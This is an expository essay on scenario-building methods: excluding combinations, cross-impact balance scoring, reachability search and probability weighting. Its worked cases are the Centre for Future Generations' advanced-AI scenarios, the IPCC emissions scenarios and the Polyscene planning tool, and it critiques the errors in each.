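The Centre for Future Generations applied the method to advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025, for an audience of policymakers. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI (it says 25, though its lists contain only 22). It then looked for factors that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped ten as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through other factors, such as a shortage of AI chips or a public backlash. It dropped three as "downstream", meaning that they mostly follow from other factors: job losses, rapid uptake of AI, and a decisive strategic advantage. Nine yes/no factors remained:

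| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | Agents could speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Protections in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
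| Scalable alignment | A known method reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge their work |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
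| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage from AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict AI development above some threshold |

Nine factors with two levels each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Dropping uptake and job losses was reasonable for a study of how AI development might go, but without them the table, like the one by Kilian and colleagues, is a poor guide to office work.

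The Centre's staff then judged pairs and triplets of levels, and discarded those that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They published four exclusions:

| Excluded levels | The Centre's reason | Left at the end if only this returns |
|---|---|---|
| No automated R&D, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI systems remain less capable | 252 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | These can't hold together while companies lead AI development | 240 |
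| Powerful open-weight models, no large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers | 280 |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated R&D | AI would probably not become a top security priority without the gains from automated research | 252 |

Together these four leave 210 combinations, or 41 per cent of the table. Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight joint settings, of which five remain. Seven of the eight joint settings of front-runner, US lead and agreement remain, as do three of the four for open models and guardrails. The useful agents factor keeps both its settings, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

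The Centre excluded the alignment and open-model cases because it considered them irrelevant. It says that it left out harmless open models for reasons other than their being unlikely. Without those two exclusions, 336 combinations would remain, so the Centre's published judgements about what could plausibly happen removed only about a third of the table.

### Errors in the published exclusions

The Centre for Future Generations says it left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. But the pair printed beside this explanation is powerful open models and guardrails that fail. Anyone who applied the printed pair would delete the futures with misuse and keep the ones without it, the reverse of what the Centre wanted. The total would still be 210, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake.

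Changing "fail" to "hold" would not entirely fix the exclusion, because the guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, and those protections could work perfectly while criminals use open models. The table has no level that means "no large-scale misuse", so the Centre could not have expressed this exclusion exactly.

The exclusion about the front-runner has a similar flaw. The Centre defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but describes it as at least a year when explaining the exclusion. Under the original definition, the exclusion makes sense if the front-runner is American, because a developer a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is behind, which counts as less than a year ahead, so the combination is consistent. Applied literally, the exclusion removes every future in which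 a Chinese developer leads the world by a year without an international agreement. Nothing in the Centre's explanation suggests it meant to rule these futures out.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

Excluding combinations narrowed the set less than grouping them did. The Centre for Future Generations went from 210 combinations to about ten by grouping them around situations it considered important for policy. One was a close race, in which AI research is automated, the US has only a narrow lead, and there is no international agreement. This situation covers 24 of the 210 combinations. The staff asked whether changing another factor, such as open models or alignment, would alter what the scenario meant for decision-makers. If not, they merged the variation into another scenario.

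They had expected roughly ten, so as not to overwhelm readers. (The UK government's AI scenarios went from 32 combinations to 13 and then to five.) Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and the result was five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre later added projections of training compute to them.

The ten endings include distinctions that the 512 combinations do not capture. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, until experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff. The Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each outcome. None of the nine factors is about war, so both endings could have the same levels, and more work on the table would not have revealed the possibility of a standoff.

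There are reasons for four exclusions, but no list showing which of the surviving combinations went into which group, so a reader can't trace the published scenarios back to the table. This matters little if policymakers only want ten thought-provoking stories, but much more if someone takes the lowest and highest outcomes in those stories as limits on what could happen.

### Impossible, implausible and irrelevant

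Forecasters may delete a combination because it is impossible, implausible, or irrelevant to the purpose of the study. Deleting impossible combinations rules out nothing that could happen, but an implausible combination could still occur, and an irrelevant one may even be likely. The table doesn't show why each combination was deleted, and people tend to treat them all as impossible afterwards.

Johansen treats implausible combinations as impossible. His experts excluded a full occupation of Norway based on their judgement of Russia's capacity, yet he describes the 12 remaining combinations as containing "all possible security challenges" to the country. They contain only the challenges that his group considered realistic at the time. He concedes at the end of the paper that nobody can be certain of having found every scenario.

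The Centre for Future Generations' exclusion of rivalry without automated research has the same problem, and its own Arms Race scenario casts doubt on it. In that scenario, the US government starts a secret national project in 2026, after an AI model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and China soon responds. The rivalry therefore escalates because of hacking, before large numbers of AI agents dramatically accelerate research in late 2027. The Centre could reply that its levels describe where each future ends up, but then policymakers could learn nothing from the exclusion about the years before automation, when they might still prevent a race.

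Leaving out irrelevant futures causes no problem unless someone then makes a claim about the whole range. The Centre chose not to say how likely its scenarios were, yet one of its main conclusions is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Its separate reason is that even today's AI would change society if people adopted it widely. That may be right, but the scenario set can't support the conclusion, because the Centre deliberately left out a group of relatively harmless futures. Powerful open models always lead to trouble in the scenarios because of that editorial decision.

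### Exclusions that had already come true

The combination of no automated research and no scalable alignment matched the real world when the Centre for Future Generations finished its work in April 2025. The best score it could find on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was 0.75, where 1 matches a strong human-made solution. Developers also had no proven way to align systems whose work humans can no longer judge, and they still had none in October 2026. It is harder to tell whether agents had tripled the pace of AI research by then, because the Centre's definition of automated research covers the entire research process, while figures such as the share of code that AI writes cover only part of it.

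Two of the Centre's five scenarios also seem to fall under this exclusion. In Plateau, AI progress stalls. In Big AI, agents speed up research by 50 per cent, far short of threefold, and nobody discovers a method of scalable alignment. The Centre probably meant that it would not vary alignment in futures without automated research, which is sensible. But as written, the exclusion keeps slower futures only if somebody has solved alignment. Adding a "not relevant" level to the alignment factor, as Ritchey suggests for such cases, would have avoided this.

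The exclusion of scenarios with powerful but harmless open models had not been tested by April 2025. The Centre took Grok 3 as the largest training run completed in 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is less than half of what its definition of a powerful open model requires. For later years, an analyst would need to know how much computing power was used to train the largest downloadable model, and whether anyone had used such a model to cause harm on the scale the Centre specifies, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

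Rivalry without automated research is harder to check. An analyst can add up what governments spend on AI, but the Centre's definition also requires each government to be seeking a decisive advantage over the other. Officials may deny having that aim, or claim it to win funding. A group that wants to learn from its mistakes should define levels so that outsiders can later tell whether an excluded pair has occurred.

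### Keeping exclusions reversible

Ritchey tells groups to write down the reason for each judgement immediately, because they will soon forget it. They should expect questions about the pairs they accepted as well as those they rejected, and have an example ready for each. For a forecast, it helps to record whether each rejected pair was ruled out on logical, empirical or normative grounds or for lack of relevance, along with the evidence, how confident the group is, and what would change its mind. A group that rules out acceleration under a compute limit might note "empirical, moderate confidence, drop this if algorithms alone produce faster progress".

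The group can use these notes to count how many combinations remain under different standards. If it deletes only logical contradictions from the 48-combination table, all 48 remain. If it also deletes combinations that contain a doubtful pair, 27 remain. If the group publishes both numbers, readers can see that the whole reduction depends on judgement.

The group can then restore its weakest exclusion and see what changes. In the example, allowing a narrow gap to be paired with safeguards that hold raises the number of combinations from 27 to 36. In the Centre's table, restoring harmless open models raises it from 210 to 280. The group should also work out the outcomes of the restored combinations and check whether any fall outside the current range.

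Before rejecting a pair on empirical grounds, a group can ask one member to spend ten minutes writing the most believable story in which the pair occurs. This is a quick way to follow the advice in Ritchey to stay open to combinations that look strange at first. If anyone finds the story convincing, the group should mark the pair "unlikely" and keep it in the table.

Some exclusions will remain because 210 futures are too many to write up, and the range then needs a condition. Suppose the office-work group excludes the future with rapid progress, wide adoption, strong open models and working safeguards, and the highest value among the rest is 60 per cent. The group can claim that AI systems will do at most 60 per cent of office work only if it adds "unless open models nearly catch up and safeguards still hold".

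## Testing which combinations are stable or reachable

A combination can pass every pairwise check and still describe 2030 poorly. Its levels may undermine each other too much for it to last, or it may be impossible to reach from the present in time. Cross-impact balance tests stability by adding up how strongly the levels support or undermine each other. Planning software can test reachability by searching for a chain of events that leads from today to the combination. The two tests often disagree, which matters a lot to anyone who wants a range for a particular year.

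### Scoring the influences

Weimer-Jehle proposed cross-impact balance in 2006. The analyst scores how strongly each level of each factor promotes or hinders every level of the other factors, often from −3 (strongly hinders) to 3 (strongly promotes). *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, a short guide from the Cascade Institute, which uses the method to study interacting global crises, lists literature reviews, expert consultation and experienced estimation as sources for the scores.

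Influence has a direction, so the analyst needs two scores for each pair of levels, one for each direction. For example, fast progress in AI may lead governments to write strict rules, while strict rules may slow progress. Pairwise exclusion needs only one judgment per pair.

To test a combination, the analyst works out how much support each level of a factor gets from the levels that the other factors have in that combination:

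support for level *l* of factor *j* = sum of C(*i* → *j*, *l*) over all other factors *i*

Here C(*i* → *j*, *l*) is the score for the influence of factor *i*, at its level in this combination, on level *l* of factor *j*. The combination is consistent if every factor's present level has at least as much support as each of its other levels.

Suppose a group scores three factors: capability growth (slow or fast), adoption (limited or wide) and rules on AI (light or strict).

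| Level | Effect on capability | Effect on adoption | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | | limited, 2 | light, 1 |
| Fast capability | | wide, 2 | strict, 2 |
| Limited adoption | slow, 2 | | light, 1 |
| Wide adoption | fast, 2 | | strict, 1 |
| Light rules | fast, 1 | wide, 1 | |
| Strict rules | slow, 1 | limited, 1 | |

The opposite level always gets the same score with a minus sign. For example, fast capability gives wide adoption 2 and limited adoption −2.

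The group discards the combination of fast capability, wide adoption and light rules because the scores imply that governments would tighten the rules. Fast capability gets 2 from wide adoption and 1 from light rules, so its support is 3, while slow capability would get −3. Wide adoption also gets 2 + 1 = 3. But light rules get −2 from fast capability and −1 from wide adoption, for a total of −3, while strict rules would get 3.

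The table below gives the support for each factor's level. Because the scores mirror each other, a level passes if its support is zero or more.

| Combination | Capability | Adoption | Rules | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, limited, light | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| slow, limited, strict | 3 | 3 | −2 | no |
| slow, wide, light | −3 | −1 | 0 | no |
| slow, wide, strict | −1 | −3 | 0 | no |
| fast, limited, light | −1 | −3 | −1 | no |
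| fast, limited, strict | −3 | −1 | 1 | no |
| fast, wide, light | 3 | 3 | −3 | no |
| fast, wide, strict | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

Two of the eight combinations survive. In one, AI improves slowly, few firms use it and governments regulate it lightly. In the other, AI improves fast, firms use it widely and governments regulate it strictly. A group judging pairs of levels would probably also have kept the combination of fast improvement, wide use and light regulation, since no two of those levels exclude each other.

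### How much depends on one score

Suppose someone in the group argues that strict rules would hold capability back much more, and changes that score from −1 to −3. In the fast, wide, strict combination, fast capability now gets 2 from wide adoption and −3 from strict rules. Its total of −1 is lower than slow capability's 1, so the combination fails. The only future left is slow, limited and light.

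If rules don't change the figures in the earlier office-work example, the two surviving combinations give an envelope of 10 to 60 per cent. Changing one score reduces it to 10 per cent, even though none of the participants has changed their mind about how fast AI could improve if left alone.

The scores have no unit, so it is hard to say whether 1 or 3 is right. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) point out in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’* that multiplying all the scores for the influences on one factor by the same number leaves the consistent combinations unchanged, so only the relative strength of those influences matters. The group in the example therefore has to decide whether strict rules slow AI more than wide adoption speeds it up. At a score of 2, the two influences cancel out, and the fast future still counts as consistent because a tie is enough.

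The group can at least test how large an error would change its result, and it is useful to publish that alongside the result. In the original table, changing a single influence by one point never removes either surviving combination, but changing one by two points can.

Adding the scores also assumes that an influence has the same strength whatever the levels of the other factors, so it can miss conflicts among three levels, just as judging pairs can. The analyst can write a special rule for such cases, but then has one more judgement to defend.

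### A future that misses by one point

Kemp-Benedict and colleagues illustrate their method with a slightly larger, made-up example. It has three global factors: trade (free, nationalist or mixed), security (relaxed, moderate or alert) and the economy (declining, stagnant, moderate growth or rapid growth). Four of the 36 combinations are consistent, two with a stagnant economy and two with moderate growth.

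The combinations that passed the test include neither economic decline nor rapid growth. No combination with a declining economy could have passed, because stagnation gets at least two points more support than decline under every kind of trade, and no level of security favours decline. Rapid growth came much closer. With free trade and moderate security, it gets 2 points of support and moderate growth gets 3. Trade and security both pass the test in that combination, so a one-point change in one cell of the table would be enough to bring rapid growth into the set.

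An analyst who uses such a set to bound economic growth should therefore examine the combinations that narrowly failed the test as well as those that passed, particularly at the ends of the range.

Kemp-Benedict and colleagues also test whether the four surviving futures withstand a disturbance. Starting from one of them, their program lets each factor move to any level whose support is at most three points below that of its current level. It then lets the factors settle again and records where they end up. The two stagnant futures turn into each other, and so do the two with moderate growth, so the program merges each pair, leaving two futures. Fewer futures would merge if the permitted disturbance were smaller, so the number of stable futures depends on the size the analyst chooses.

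### Stability takes time

Analysts can also trace how an inconsistent combination would change. In the usual procedure, called succession, a computer moves every factor to its best-supported level, recalculates the support, and continues until nothing changes or the sequence repeats.

In the three-factor example, fast, wide and light becomes fast, wide and strict in one step. If strict rules have the higher score of 3, capability then slows, firms cut back, and governments relax the rules, in that order. The sequence is believable, but its steps have no dates and depend on how the factors are updated. Under the original scores, slow, wide and strict alternates endlessly with fast, limited and strict if all the factors change at once. From the same starting point, the sequence ends in the fast future if capability changes first and in the slow one if adoption does.

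The missing dates are a serious problem for a forecast. The group discarded the fast, wide and light combination because governments would tighten the rules, but a parliament can take years to pass a law, so the world could easily be in that combination in 2030. Since light rules encourage adoption, AI systems may do more office work in that combination than in any other. Discarding it as unstable could therefore wrongly lower the top of the range.

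A simple precaution is to include today's combination in the table. If it fails the test, the world can spend at least some time in combinations that fail. This happened in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a study of Germany's energy transition whose 2025 starting point was not in equilibrium under the study's own scores.

### Testing a published set

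Cross-impact balance can also show what an existing scenario set leaves out. The best-known case concerns the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. Its 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 are built around four storylines about population, economic growth, technology and how closely countries work together. Climate researchers used the scenarios as inputs to their models for years.

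In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) scored how the factors behind the four storylines influence one another. They then ranked a very large number of combinations of these factors by consistency, including many the panel had never written up. The storylines varied widely in consistency, and the published set had too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

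One group of SRES scenarios already assumes heavy use of fossil fuels, so the finding that there are too few such scenarios doesn't by itself raise the top of the emissions range. It matters more to a reader who counts scenarios and concludes that a kind of future with few scenarios must be unlikely. The finding is about the logic of the storylines under one set of scores, not about how actual emissions compared with them.

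### Large tables

A table with 15 factors, each with three levels, needs 1,890 scores and has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 combinations. To test one combination, a computer finds the support for each of the 45 levels by adding 14 scores. Testing every combination therefore takes about nine billion additions, which an efficient program can do in minutes on an ordinary computer. But with 25 such factors, there are 847 billion combinations.

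Kemp-Benedict and colleagues note that efficient methods can solve a large table in a reasonable time when most factors hardly affect one another. When nearly every factor affects every other, they suggest solving the large-scale factors first and treating the result as a single factor. For example, trade, security and the economy would become one factor, "state of the world", with a level for each stable future.

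That shortcut works only if events on the smaller scale can't move the world into a different state. A study of how Portuguese firms adopt AI could probably treat the international race between developers as a fixed background, but a study of American AI companies couldn't, because their decisions are a large part of the race.

The other option is sampling, in which the program starts from many random combinations and follows each one by succession until it settles. More starting points increase confidence that the program has found every stable combination, but they can't guarantee it. The program can easily miss a stable combination that few starting points lead to, and that combination may set one end of the range.

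### Asking a language model for the scores

Writing down 1,890 scores is a lot of work for workshop participants. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* lists the time involved, the reliance on a few experts and the inconsistency of their judgements among the common criticisms of such methods. This may partly explain why *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) only "encouraged" developers to use cross-impact analysis, the wider family of methods, but strongly recommended the Delphi technique of collecting expert forecasts. The paper cites a study by Kilian and colleagues as an application of cross-impact analysis to AI, but the study's averaged ratings don't measure influence and can't support a balance test.

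Ross and Ross replaced the workshop with one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, playing five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but to end each item with one agreed answer and the reasons for it. The simulated experts settled on 15 factors with three levels each, then gave each influence a score from −3 to 3 and a confidence code from 1 to 5. Readers can look up the reasoning behind any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

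The confidence codes make the result more informative than one based on a single table of scores. For each run, the program draws every score at random around the agreed value, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest. The spread widens for later years. The program then moves from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, adding random shocks. Ross and Ross ran it 10,000 times. One reason to simulate is that testing all 14 million combinations is feasible for one table but much harder for thousands.

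Suppose the group in the three-factor example had the lowest level of confidence in its score of 1 for the effect of strict rules on capability. If the draws follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of them will exceed 2, and in those runs the fast future is no longer consistent. With the highest level of confidence, this would almost never happen. So the group would learn that its fast future depends on a score it isn't sure about.

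The share of runs in which a future occurs is not its probability, though it looks like one. It reflects how unsure the simulated experts were about their scores and how large the analyst made the shocks. Ross and Ross draw confidence intervals around these shares, but with 10,000 runs such an interval extends at most one percentage point either way. It measures the luck of the draw and would be just as narrow if all the scores were wrong. (Other cross-impact methods do set out to produce probabilities.)

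The procedure is also poor at finding sudden breaks. The shocks only shift the scores slightly around their agreed values, and Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method does not model a change of regime, in which the influences would be different. At a later stage, the simulated panel screened out pathways with large jumps that lacked a credible story. An AI study that did the same could discard its scenarios of abrupt progress.

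Ross and Ross, whose paper has not been peer-reviewed, give no figure for how closely the five simulated experts agreed and do not compare the scores with those of human experts. Agreement among the five would be little evidence that the scores are accurate, since one model produced all of them and they would tend to share its mistakes. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts.

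Studies of related tasks have had mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of simulated experts with two human panels that had estimated the chance of someone developing malware with a language model's help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, less than the difference between the two human panels. On one task, however, the models' estimates were 51 to 61 per cent, while the humans' were 30 to 39 per cent.

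*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) used security surveys, and the models did worse. Their answers changed from run to run and had little in common with those of six human experts. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, so there was no clear standard for judging the models.

Neither study tested cross-impact scores. A reasonable compromise for now is to let a model draft the table, change each score in turn to see which ones affect which combinations survive, and have people debate those scores, of which there may be only a few dozen.

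### Reaching a combination from the present

A stable combination may still be unreachable by 2030. To test for this, the analyst needs a starting point and a list of events that can change it.

Suppose that capability growth is now fast, adoption limited and rules light, and that the analyst allows three events:

- firms adopt AI widely, which requires fast capability growth;
- governments tighten the rules, which requires wide adoption;
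- capability growth slows, which requires strict rules.

Only one chain of events is possible. It leads to fast-wide-light, then to fast-wide-strict, and then to slow-wide-strict. Only the second of these combinations is stable, and the chain reaches it after two events. The chain never reaches the other stable combination, slow-limited-light.

This result depends on the list of events. If the analyst adds "training methods stop working", which needs no new rules, capability can slow at once, and the combination "slow, limited and light" can be reached in one event. Overlooking an event removes futures from the set, just as overlooking a factor does.

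*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) automates this kind of search. The analyst specifies the starting situation, the possible events, the conditions and effects of each event, and the largest number of events a story may contain. The program then finds every end state that a permitted story can produce and writes out one story for each.

Several rules keep the stories sensible. Each action must serve one of the actor's aims, respond to an action directed at the actor, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Events must be causally linked, and two facts that the analyst has declared incompatible can't both hold at the same time.

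Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The factors are whether the oil producers' cartel is united and whether the Middle East is at war. With a limit of three events per story, the program finds two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. The limit excludes a future with both a war and a divided cartel because it takes four events.

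The remaining future, a united cartel and peace, is missing because Shell was assumed to expect it already. By default, the program drops any end state that matches the organisation's expectation, and any story that leaves the organisation's main concerns unchanged. These rules make sense for a planning exercise meant to challenge managers, but they are a mistake when estimating the range of outcomes, because the expected future may well be the one that happens. A forecaster should switch both rules off, which the program allows.

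### Six countries and fifteen possible wars

For a larger case, Abdelwahed and colleagues chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The program uses 65 types of action, from public statements to attacks, and its starting state, set at 1 January 2021, comes largely from a database of news events. For a war to start in the program, one country must mass its forces and then strike, and a threat must come first if the two were not already hostile.

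With a budget of five events, the program reaches eight of the 32,768 combinations. This is a far larger reduction than pairwise exclusion achieves in most tables, but much of it comes from the budget. The program reaches five combinations with four events, nine with six, and eleven with seven. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose five because it is the smallest budget that allows two wars at once. The period from 2021 to 2026 does not itself limit the number of relevant events to five.

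They then compared the eight combinations with what happened up to 1 January 2026. Of the five pairs of countries that go to war in at least one of the stories, three fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs, Iran and Ukraine and Russia and the United States, did not. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace fought either.

Someone picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about once in 45 attempts. But random picking is a weak comparison, because the program's starting data already described seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three wars. Simply listing those seven would have produced four false alarms. The search reduced that to two by correctly leaving out wars between Russia and Israel and between China and the United States.

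The set did less well on combinations, which are what it is supposed to bound. From 22 to 24 June 2025, all three wars were under way at once. None of the eight combinations contains more than two wars, and neither do the three extra ones that a budget of seven adds. If the outcome quantity had been the number of simultaneous wars among these countries, the actual figure would have gone above the envelope. (By the end of the period only Russia and Ukraine were still at war, and the set does include that combination.)

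### The factories that stopped

A second case, about shipping, has a clearer miss. Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled a European manufacturer whose parts arrive from Asia through the Suez Canal. The program found futures in which ships take another route, as they did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea, but none in which the manufacturer stops production. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because of the diversions.

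In the model, a stoppage needs a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock, which is already more than five events. Raising the budget to seven still doesn't produce one. Counting events is a poor substitute for counting months, because each late delivery uses up one event however long the delay lasts, while in reality one long diversion can cause many late deliveries.

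A model of AI scenarios could fail in the same way. If its author treats each improvement in AI systems as a separate event, a budget of five events allows only five improvements by 2030, even if developers make dozens. The scenario with the fastest progress requires the longest chain of events, so a tight budget will tend to exclude the top of the range first.

The program also got the end state right but the cause wrong. In its story, an accident blocks the canal, ships divert, and the authorities clear the blockage. In reality, ships diverted because of a series of attacks. The error hardly matters to a company that only wants to know whether ships might divert, but it matters to one that wants to know what to watch for.

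### Writing the model after the events

Abdelwahed and colleagues published *Polyscene* in 2026, when they knew how the five years had turned out. As a precaution, they set the thresholds for the conflict case using news from 2020 and drew the shipping events from sources older than 2021. But they set the threshold for a closed shipping route using the March 2021 Suez Canal blockage, which falls inside the test period. They report that event without counting it as a success and present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

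Hindsight can also influence choices that seem neutral. Five of the six countries in the conflict case fought in one of the three wars, but somebody choosing six countries in January 2021 might have picked India, Pakistan or North Korea. The definition of war is another such choice. In the starting data, a war requires at least 280 uses of force by each side in one week, while in the comparison with later events, a two-day exchange of strikes is enough. Some of the successes might not count under the stricter definition.

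These results could arise without anyone deliberately tuning the model. Someone who knows that Iran and Israel exchanged missiles will naturally include the conditions that make such an exchange possible, and will notice if the program fails to produce it. Publishing the countries, events, thresholds and budget now, and leaving them unchanged until 2031, would avoid this problem.

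## Deciding whether to give scenarios probabilities

After removing combinations and testing the rest for stability, an analyst has a set of possible futures but doesn't know how likely each one is. Scenario writers have argued for decades about whether to assign probabilities. Climate researchers had an unusually clear version of this argument in 2001, over the 40 emissions scenarios that Schweizer and Kriegler later tested for consistency.

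### The dispute over the emissions scenarios

The IPCC's writing team declined to say which of its scenarios was most likely and called all the scenario groups "equally sound". It told readers not to treat the share of scenarios with a given result as its likelihood, and warned them against building a best estimate from the set. It recommended using at least six of the scenarios, which together captured most of the range.

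Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, had pressed the team for "a subjective probability assessment for less expert users", as he recalls in a passage quoted in Morgan's *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. He thought that without one, policy analysts would have to work out the implied probabilities themselves. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people must assess how likely global warming is in order to combat it.

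Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied to him that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers need to study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. A common reason for this view is that probabilities come from repeated trials, but the twenty-first century will happen only once.

Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, concedes that any probability of a future event is partly subjective, and says this leaves the question of which probabilities to use and whose. But he still favors giving policymakers probabilities. He defines risk as probability times consequences, so a policymaker who knows only the consequences can't judge the risk. He thinks policymakers do better with an expert's subjective probability than with one they have made up themselves.

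The argument continued in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, where Lawrence (2020) again opposed relying on probabilities to assess climate risk.

### Users who supply their own weights

Schneider's prediction came true within three months. The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. On 20 July 2001, Wigley and Raper published *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, which assigned probabilities to warming within that range. They had no probabilities for the emissions scenarios, so they treated 35 of them as equally likely. They divided climate sensitivity (how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles) into 25 equally probable slices, and three other uncertain quantities into five slices each. Then they ran a simple climate model on every combination, which took 35 × 25 × 5 × 5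 × 5 = 109,375 runs.

The middle 90 per cent of Wigley and Raper's results lay between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and warming above 5.8°C had a probability of only 0.6 per cent. These probabilities showed policymakers that the top end of the range was unlikely, which the range alone didn't show. Wigley and Raper add that the true uncertainty may be wider, because they left out sudden changes in the climate and possible errors in the structure of their model.

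The result also depends on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC's team happened to write, and the team had warned against reading the set that way. Wigley and Raper acknowledge that the assumption of equal likelihood needs more investigation. If Schweizer and Kriegler are right that the set had too few carbon-intensive futures, equal weights make high emissions look less likely than they should.

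Equal weights are arbitrary because they depend on how the analyst divides up the scenarios. In the office-work table with four scenarios, each gets 25 per cent, including the one in which AI systems do 60 per cent of office work. If the analyst splits that scenario into two versions, one with powerful open models and one without, the set has five scenarios, and the probability that AI systems do 60 per cent of office work rises from 25 to 40 per cent without any new evidence about AI.

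So Schneider was right that withholding probabilities doesn't stop readers from using them. It doesn't follow that experts' numbers would be good ones.

### Choosing a policy without probabilities

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) criticize the predict-then-act approach, in which experts supply probabilities and the policymaker picks the option with the best expected result. They argue that it can fail under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts' probabilities may then be inaccurate, and decision-makers will tend to believe whichever ones suit their existing priorities. Lempert and colleagues propose starting with the available policies instead, testing each one against many possible futures, and looking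 for the conditions under which it does badly.

Suppose a ministry can set up a retraining scheme now for €2 billion. The scheme will prevent €10 billion of losses if AI systems do more than half of office work in 2030, and none otherwise. On average it pays for itself if the probability of AI systems doing that much office work is above 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10), so the ministry doesn't need to know the exact probability. Experts whose estimates range from 30 to 70 per cent disagree a lot about the future, but they should all recommend the scheme.

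Lempert and colleagues used this approach to show how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would have to be before a policymaker should abandon one robust strategy for another. The other uncertainties in their analysis had little effect on the choice of strategy, so experts could concentrate on these two.

This needs much less than a full set of probabilities, but the ministry still has to judge whether p is above 20 per cent. It could avoid even that by choosing the option whose worst mistake costs least. If it sets up the scheme needlessly, it wastes €2 billion. If it does nothing and the losses occur, it ends up €8 billion worse off than with the scheme. Under this rule the ministry would therefore choose the scheme, but it would do so even if everybody agreed that the chance of needing it was one in a million. It could exclude the future in which the losses occur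 as too far-fetched, but that would itself be a judgement of probability.

Policymakers can choose a policy without probabilities if it does at least as well as every alternative in every future considered. That is rare, because most precautions have downsides in the futures where nobody needs them. Someone also has to choose which futures to consider, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act.

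### Why a single scenario has almost no probability

Some people resist giving scenarios probabilities because they try to attach them to single, detailed stories. Morgan points out that a scenario giving exact values over time is like a line drawn through a space of possible futures. If the values can vary continuously, any one line has a probability of zero, but a region of the space can have a substantial probability. For example, AI systems will almost certainly not do exactly 60 per cent of office work in 2030, but they might well do between 50 and 70 per cent.

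When each factor has a limited number of levels, the probability of one combination is small but not zero. The average is about 2 per cent in the 48-combination table and one in 15 million in the table by Kilian and colleagues. Each detail in the written story lowers the probability further. If a story has ten details, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A low probability for one story is therefore weak evidence about whether something like it will happen.

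It makes more sense to weight groups of combinations. Like the levels of a factor, the groups must be complete and mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The 48 combinations, for instance, form six groups of eight according to capability growth and adoption. Some experts might weight them like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Limited adoption | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
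| Capability growth slows | 15% | 10% |
| Capability growth continues | 20% | 30% |
| Capability growth accelerates | 5% | 20% |

The experts can check these numbers by adding up the cells for each outcome. The totals are 25 per cent for acceleration and 60 per cent for wide adoption, and if either surprises them, they should revise the cells. They have given 5 per cent to acceleration with limited adoption, a combination that the group in the earlier example deleted.

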